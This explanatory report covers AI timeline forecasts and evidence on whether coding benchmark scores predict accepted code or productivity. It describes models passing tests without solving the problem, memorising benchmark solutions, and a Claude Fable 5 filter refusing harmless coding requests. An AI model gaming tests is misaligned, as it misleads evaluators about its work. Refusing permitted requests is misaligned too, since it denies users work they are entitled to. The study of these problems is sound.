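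The three estimates for this gap differ by a factor of six, and no available data could show which is best. The method also assumes a version of the constant-lag view, since every gap has a finite length in months of ordinary AI progress. Lifland mentioned a reason to doubt that view. Progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the real-world impact had been smaller than he would have expected.

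### The resulting dates

Finally, the forecasters adjusted their results for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. All these dates assume no catastrophe, no major supply disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

| Forecast for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
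| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted for outside factors, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Time horizon extension, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |

None of the adjusted medians is 2027. The scenario uses that year because it was among the most likely single years in every model, and a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks well before its median. Lifland's adjusted median was about a year later than his preferred model's, mainly because he suspected the model contained mistakes he had not found.

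### Faster-than-exponential growth

The growth pattern mattered so much in the worked example because the forecast's faster-than-exponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes *t₁* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

When *d* is below 1, the total time never exceeds t₁ / (1 − d), however many doublings there are. Lifland and Jurkovic used t₁ = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, which gives a limit of 45 months. In their model, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, even without any feedback from AI research.

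A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the forecast in June 2025 and objected strongly to this curve. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on *t₁* and *d*, so it is the same whether today's horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Titotal also thought the forecasters had given far too much weight to faster-than-exponential growth, and showed that many different curves fit METR's past data but give very different forecasts.

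The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable. Under their rule, for example, a system with a horizon of about one second, ten doublings below 15 minutes, would have a doubling time of 13 months. This answers the nanosecond example well. But the date still depends almost entirely on *d*, which nobody has measured, and on a doubling time that METR's data can't determine precisely.

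They have two arguments for expecting *d* to be below 1. One is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since METR defines a task's length by how long people need for it. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such systems are possible. Kwa and colleagues made the same argument in METR's original paper. Lifland supports it with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times, who would have time for 100 attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, they would succeed on 87% of the tasks.

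In April 2025 the forecasters were unsure of this argument. METR measures whether AI systems complete tasks, not whether they outperform people, who also succeed less often on longer tasks. A system could therefore outperform everyone at every task length and still have a finite time horizon. The forecasters now think this is less likely. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential. They don't expect growth to stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superhuman, but they accept that it could. In that case, the faster curve would do little to help date an automated coder.

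Their other argument is that different skills matter as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and error correction. These skills are much the same across long projects, so an AI system that improves at them should improve on all long tasks at once.

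This seems plausible, but it is very hard to quantify. Lifland estimated *d* by comparing the difficulty of different jumps, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied a *d* of 0.93. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a *d* of 0.93, but after only 15 months with 0.7. He settled on 0.92 for the next model.

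Kokotajlo and his coauthors agree with Titotal that the recent acceleration in METR's data is weak evidence. Titotal considered it a blip or a new exponential trend. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause is that AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it uses most of their training compute.

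#### What the authors corrected

Titotal also found that the model gave implausible results when run backwards in time, largely because of a programming error in the feedback loop. For example, suppose AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters meant the speedup halfway there to be 1.87 times, but their code made it 3.06 times. Fixing the error moved the median by about nine months. It also made the faster-than-exponential curve fit past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The forecasters admit that this was lucky, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

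Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted the largest single correction, which was for diminishing returns to software research. It moved the time horizon extension's median by 13 months. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median for that method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on models that have neither a strong theory nor a record of matching data. AI Futures Project replied that the alternative is "vibes", and that people can't avoid the question anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how long lawyers will be needed, even if she never thinks about AI. I think a median forecast that moves by 27 months after two outsiders read the code is no basis for a plan that depends on getting the year right. But a 30%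 chance of automation by 2027 would still have been a good reason to prepare for it, and titotal also recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, whose first milestone is the automated coder instead of the superhuman coder. The model still extends METR's time horizon to a required length, but it relates the horizon to effective compute instead of directly to calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If companies can't buy chips or hire researchers as quickly as before, the horizon grows more slowly. As AI takes over more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain.

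With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, which is 3.25 to 5 years later than in the old time horizon extension, depending on the growth pattern. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research before the milestone | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
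| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year later |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year later |

The first row includes the correction for diminishing returns and the bug that titotal found. Only about 0.6 years of the total shift came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. The forecast moved mostly because the forecasters improved their account of how coding affects research.

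Both forecasters then considered what the model might have missed. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes, as before, and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's late 2029 date but widened the range around it. He said his intuition pointed to an earlier date but that he mostly trusted the model over it.

The results remained very sensitive to the growth pattern. When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth and kept his other inputs, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of four months, it arrived in 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the factor for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and it calls this sensitivity unreasonable. It also argues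 that the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters make the model harder to understand and easier to overfit, and it offers an alternative with eight. The alternative predicts 99% automation of AI research and development, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, in about 2032.

### The 2026 updates

In its first update of 2026, AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's newer task collection, added recent models including Claude Opus 4.6, and cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

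A rough calculation can estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes contributed. The starting point is Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at 50% success, which corresponds to roughly 2.4 hours at 80%. Growing from there to his earlier requirement of three work years takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at the old doubling time. The faster doubling time saves 17 months, and the lower requirement saves another 6. His median moved by about 18 months, less than the total of 23, because his model doesn't assume steady growth.

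Opus 4.6 shortened the forecast through both its measured horizon and Kokotajlo's impression of the model. This isn't necessarily double-counting, since a model can be more useful than its horizon would lead you to expect. But if forecasters can lower the requirement whenever a new model seems impressive, the date depends on their judgment as well as METR's measurements.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines in this period. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%. It also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. In this forecast, a horizon of several years on such tasks is evidently not enough for full automation, so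 a required horizon means little unless the forecaster also specifies the kind of task.

#### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

AI Futures Project was unsure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and by August 2026 it had come to regard this uncertainty as a huge weakness. It kept the time horizon but added coding uplift and company revenue as other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. Its forecasters now average the results, giving uplift the most weight.

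The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers at AI companies twice as productive at coding (an uplift of 2), that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

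A higher final uplift changes the date very little. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in AI Futures Project's full model, would add less than four months. The current uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to April 2030. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, which would move the date to September 2027.

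The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend. But the two surveys aren't really comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. AI Futures Project argues that employees who overestimate their uplift won't distort the growth rate unless their bias is growing too, but it could well be growing if people get more enthusiastic as the tools improve. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months partly reflects the views of colleagues who think the gain is growing more slowly.

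The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the automated coder milestone. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on the company's profit margins and how much computing power it uses to serve customers.

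All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he found the agreement striking and became somewhat more confident. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its assumptions about computing power and research, so an error there would affect them all. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence than three independent measurements would provide.

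Different inputs to the model explain only part of the remaining disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. In a comment on AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August update, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. Since that update, all three have made forecasts that assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate pause could delay the automated coder without proving them wrong.

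## Do higher benchmark scores lead to more accepted code?

Few researchers have directly tested whether higher benchmark scores lead to more code that real projects will accept. METR had programmers review AI-written code that passed a benchmark's tests, and Yining Hua of Harvard University compared how much work the same developers finished with stronger and weaker models.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

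METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple scaffold, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the maintainers' tests on the model's submissions. Its staff then read 15 of them and judged whether each was ready to merge without substantial extra work.

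Claude passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions was ready to merge. The table gives the share of submissions with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
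| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether the rest of the work was done, though four submissions are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. For all 15 submissions, the estimate was 42 minutes. These estimates suggest Claude's code was still useful, but they are rough guesses by people who don't work on the projects. Both projects have unusually strict standards for tests and documentation, and agents may do better on code where these matter less.

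METR reported a later, larger test in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each pull request. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because it had not told the models to write any.

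Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

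Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which a better prompt might fix. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many were for functional errors, where the code passed the tests without solving the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also made more of these errors. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as those two models but wrote noticeably worse code.

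METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it was in 2025. METR found that the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, which would favour the persistent-gap view, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn approval rose faster than the scores. These data are too noisy to distinguish a constant lag from a growing gap.

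### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

METR's maintainers reviewed code that models had written on their own, whereas *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed developers who were using AI for their normal work. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. Three days later, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers for 19 days.

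Developers normally choose their own models, which makes simple comparisons misleading. The suspension created a natural experiment because Fable 5's users lost the model involuntarily. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those written with Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those written with Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant, so much of the apparent advantage came from differences in who used each model.

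Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can record the model's name in a pull request. Hua used these records from public GitHub projects to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 over the same weeks and had no recorded use of Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days of opening them.

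The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5's users fell by 3 points when they lost the model, while the control group's fell by 2 points on the same dates. The 2 points would reflect something that affected everyone, and only the remaining point would count as the effect of losing Fable 5. Hua made this comparison with a regression on individual pull requests:

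Y = α + γ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + ε

*Y* is 1 if the developer's pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if it wasn't. The term *α* allows for each developer's usual merge rate, *γ* for changes that affect everyone on a given day, and *ε* for chance. P0, P1 and P3 mark the pull requests that Fable 5's users opened before its release, during its first three days, and in the two weeks after it came back. The suspension is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher these users' merge rate was when they had Fable 5. Hua's main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃.

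Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with no effect. Across other ways of weighting the data and defining the outcome, the estimate ranged from −0.1 to +3.7 points. The one statistically significant estimate, +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1), came when Hua used all the developers' pull requests and gave each developer equal weight. Fable 5's users also didn't slow down while it was suspended. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

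Hua also compared the pull requests of developers who moved to a newer Claude model in the week before and the week after its release. The table shows the changes in merge rate and the gains on SWE-Bench Pro, both in percentage points.

| Change of model | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (the suspension study) | 10.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
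| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 5.1 | +1.8 | −0.6 to +4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |

Hua combined five of the six upgrades, leaving out Sonnet 5 because too few of its new users were working on other people's projects. The merge rate changed by an average of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Most of these upgrades raised the benchmark score by about 10 points or more, but none clearly raised the merge rate. A fault in Claude Code during the week after Opus 4.7's release may explain part of the fall after that upgrade.

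Developers who upgraded also merged only 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who kept using another model, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

### What a merged pull request measures

The merge rate had very little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers merged about 94% of their pull requests within seven days, and 84% of them merged every one. Fable 5's users merged about 92% during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have added only about 8 points. The top of Hua's interval, 4.3 points, would mean that Fable 5 cut unmerged pull requests by about half. The suspension data therefore don't rule out a large improvement on the work that was giving developers trouble.

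The upgrades give a much tighter upper limit on the gain, although developers chose when to switch. Hua also checked outcomes with more room to improve. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 77% of pull requests within an hour, and this barely changed afterwards. About a fifth of the pull requests with automatic checks failed at least one, and that didn't improve either. Among developers who had left at least one pull request unmerged, those who upgraded did no better afterwards than those who didn't. The high starting rate therefore can't fully explain the null result.

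A merge is also weak evidence of code quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges took less than about half an hour. Developers who accept their own code this quickly might not notice or care about the faults that led METR's maintainers to reject so much AI-written work. If so, a model that wrote cleaner code would not have a higher merge rate.

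Such faults would take up colleagues' time in review. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. They found that after companies adopted coding agents, pull requests took 49% longer to merge and reviewers returned almost twice the share for corrections, with no significant rise in finished features.

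#### Developers choose the tasks

Hua thinks the upgrades had no measurable effect mainly because developers mostly give AI agents work that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, most of whom delegated tasks that were low-stakes and easy to check. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. The upgrades don't seem to have changed these habits. Pull request descriptions didn't get longer or mention more files, and the share of new features stayed about the same.

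Suppose a developer has 100 routine tasks and 20 hard ones. An old model and a new model can each finish 95 of the routine tasks, but the old model can finish only 2 of the hard ones, while the new model can finish 8. If she gives them only routine tasks, her merge rate is 95% with either model, and her pull requests don't show that the new model is better at hard tasks.

Now suppose she trusts the new model with all 120 tasks. It finishes 103, so her merge rate falls to 86% even though she completes eight more tasks than before, an increase of about 8%. A better model can therefore lower the merge rate. The increase in her output is within Hua's interval for weekly merged work. Hua's evidence suggests that few developers delegated more in this way, but the upgrade study covers only the first week with each new model, and people may take longer to learn what else they can delegate.

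Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, also places the model's advantage in unusually hard work. Its marketing article *Working at the frontier* says in its full title that the coding company Cursor found the model ready for "the hardest 1% of problems". This isn't independent evidence, but if the advantage is roughly limited to those problems, an average over all pull requests would hardly change, however well Fable 5 did on the hardest 1%.

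This limits what Hua's result means for forecasts of an automated coder, because that milestone depends on whether AI systems can do all of an AI company's coding, including work that nobody delegates today. Developers' merges in 2026 are good evidence of how much a new model helped with the tasks they chose to give it, but poor evidence of what it could have done with harder ones. Forecasters can't treat that untested ability as proven either, since the main evidence for it is SWE-Bench Pro scores, and it is unclear how well those scores predict performance on real work.

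#### How much of the contrast was real?

The developers in the study didn't always use the stronger model when they had it. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of their recorded pull requests in its first three days but 27% after it came back. To account for this, Hua divided the main estimate by the average rise in use, 54 percentage points, and estimated that using Fable 5 on a pull request had an effect of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

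Fable 5 was also weaker at coding when it returned. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that it scored 54.8% on the company's APEX-SWE benchmark, about 10 points below its June result but still 9.5 points above Opus 4.8. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Refusals had affected comparisons of the two models from the start. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent benchmark tests of Fable 5 in which Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5's scores may therefore include some of Opus 4.8's work, which would make the measured difference between the models smaller.

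The sample is another weakness, because only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude credit. Hua repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But recorded use of Fable 5 covers only 14% of that larger sample in the first three days and 2% after its return, so even a large benefit from Fable 5 would produce a small average effect.

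### An experiment that did find a gain

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that each year of progress in language models cut the time people took to do professional tasks by about 8%. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short tasks, such as analysing an experiment or revising a financial report. Merali randomly assigned them one of 13 models or no AI, and paid a bonus for good work.

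Merali set the tasks, so this estimate avoids the problem of developers choosing easy ones. But none of the three groups were programmers, the tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and people worked through a basic chat window. For tasks that required several steps with other software, the closest to coding with an agent, the time taken fell by only 4.8% a year, which was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) also found that people worked 12.3% faster with models trained on ten times as much computing power.

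The 8% result is compatible with the GitHub findings, although Hua describes them as different. Anthropic released its main Opus upgrades in 2026 about two months apart, and a yearly cut of 8% in task time comes to about 1.4% over two months. If developers spent all the saved time on more of the same work, they would merge about 1.4% more pull requests after each upgrade. Hua's interval for weekly merged work extends up to +10.2%, so the study was far too imprecise to detect a 1.4% gain.

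An 8% yearly cut in the time people need for a task is still slow compared with progress on the benchmarks. At that rate, halving the time would take more than eight years. METR's time horizon has grown about 3.6-fold a year, even on its long-run doubling time of 196 days. The two numbers measure different things and needn't match, but a forecaster would be badly wrong to assume that people become more productive at anything like the rate at which the horizon grows.

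One possible reason for the difference is that people can make a strong model's work worse. Merali had expert graders mark what the models wrote on their own, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and worsened the strongest models' drafts. If the same happens in programming, some of a new model's ability is lost while people still work on the task with it, and that ability could appear quite suddenly once they hand over the whole task. However, Merali tested only short, self-contained tasks, and a project that depends on knowing a company's code is much harder to hand over.

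### Broken tests and the trend line

Errors in the scores can also weaken the link between scores and accepted code. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher rate. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults among the easier tasks.

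Most of the faulty tests reject correct code. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a task from SymPy, the issue describes one bug, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 exactly reproduced the human-written fix for a Django task when given a short hint about the task. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes.

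These two faults distort a trend in opposite directions. If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible, a model's score is only (1 − *b*) times its success rate on the sound ones. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which looks like slow progress. But with *b* at 16.4%, success on the sound tasks would have risen from about 90% to 97%, and failures would have fallen by more than two thirds. If models can pass the impossible tasks from memory, though, the same 6 points might contain no progress, because the 31 that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole gain. We can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

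The audit also affects METR's comparison with maintainers, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found one where a valid change failed the tests. OpenAI's results suggest the problem is more common on the hardest tasks. METR may therefore have overstated the gap a little, but the faults OpenAI found can't explain why maintainers rejected so much code that passed the tests.

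OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Some tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, while others have tests that cover too little and accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

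Scores this high are a reason for caution. The engineers thought inadequate tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and a model can pass those easily. In the other flawed tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, a correct solution might well fail. If models always failed those tasks, no score could be much above 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 89.9%, so it must have passed more than half of them, either by guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code or by remembering the original solution. Good guessing is the likelier explanation for most of these passes, because OpenAI found less sign of memorised solutions than in SWE-bench Verified.

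Guessing what a project's maintainers want is a useful skill, but an agent needs it much less when the developer can tell it what she wants. A model couldn't reach Fable 5's score of 80.0% without passing some of these tasks, but it could reach Opus 4.8's 69.2% without passing any. Part of Fable 5's 10.8-point lead in Hua's study may therefore have come from tasks on which a better score didn't mean better code.

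## What did the trial that found AI slowing developers measure, and does the result still hold?

Hua's merge rates show how often developers accepted code written with AI, but not how long the work took. METR measured working time in a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their own tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

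Most earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster or raised their output. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but models have probably seen that exercise many times in training. Other experiments followed people in their normal jobs and counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code and a developer may split one change into several. METR wanted to study real work with a measure that AI could not inflate like this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomized one among the studies it covers.

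### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and ranked about third among each project's contributors, according to the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025). The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

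Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR asked them to split up any task longer than two hours. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, access to AI could not affect what counted as one task.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete.

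In one task, a developer had to fix a text-processing function in stdlib-js that treated each extra exclamation mark after "HAPPY BIRTHDAY" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by the coin flip to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

Developers reported their own working time for each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They also recorded their screens, so METR could check whether they had followed the rules and see how they spent their time. Recording how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions, which the developers turned out to do badly.

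### The slowdown and what people expected

The trial's main result is the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A simple comparison of the averages gives a slowdown of 34%. But by chance, the tasks assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. METR adjusted for this with a regression, which reduced the estimate to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

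The table applies each forecast, and the result, to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 119 (102 to 139) |

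The confidence interval barely excludes zero, so the trial is weak evidence about the size of the slowdown. It is much stronger evidence that these developers didn't get the 20% time saving they thought they had.

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they wrongly expected AI to save them time, and still believed it had after weeks of using it. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, said in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why.

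*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found a similar pattern. Studies of developers' opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave far more neutral and negative results. However, the studies are hard to compare because they used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes.

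### Why were the developers slower?

Developers were free to ignore the AI, so access to it should not have slowed down anyone who knew when it would help. METR's first explanation is therefore that developers were too optimistic about AI and used it on tasks where it slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. They warn that the groups were too small for firm conclusions about any single explanation.

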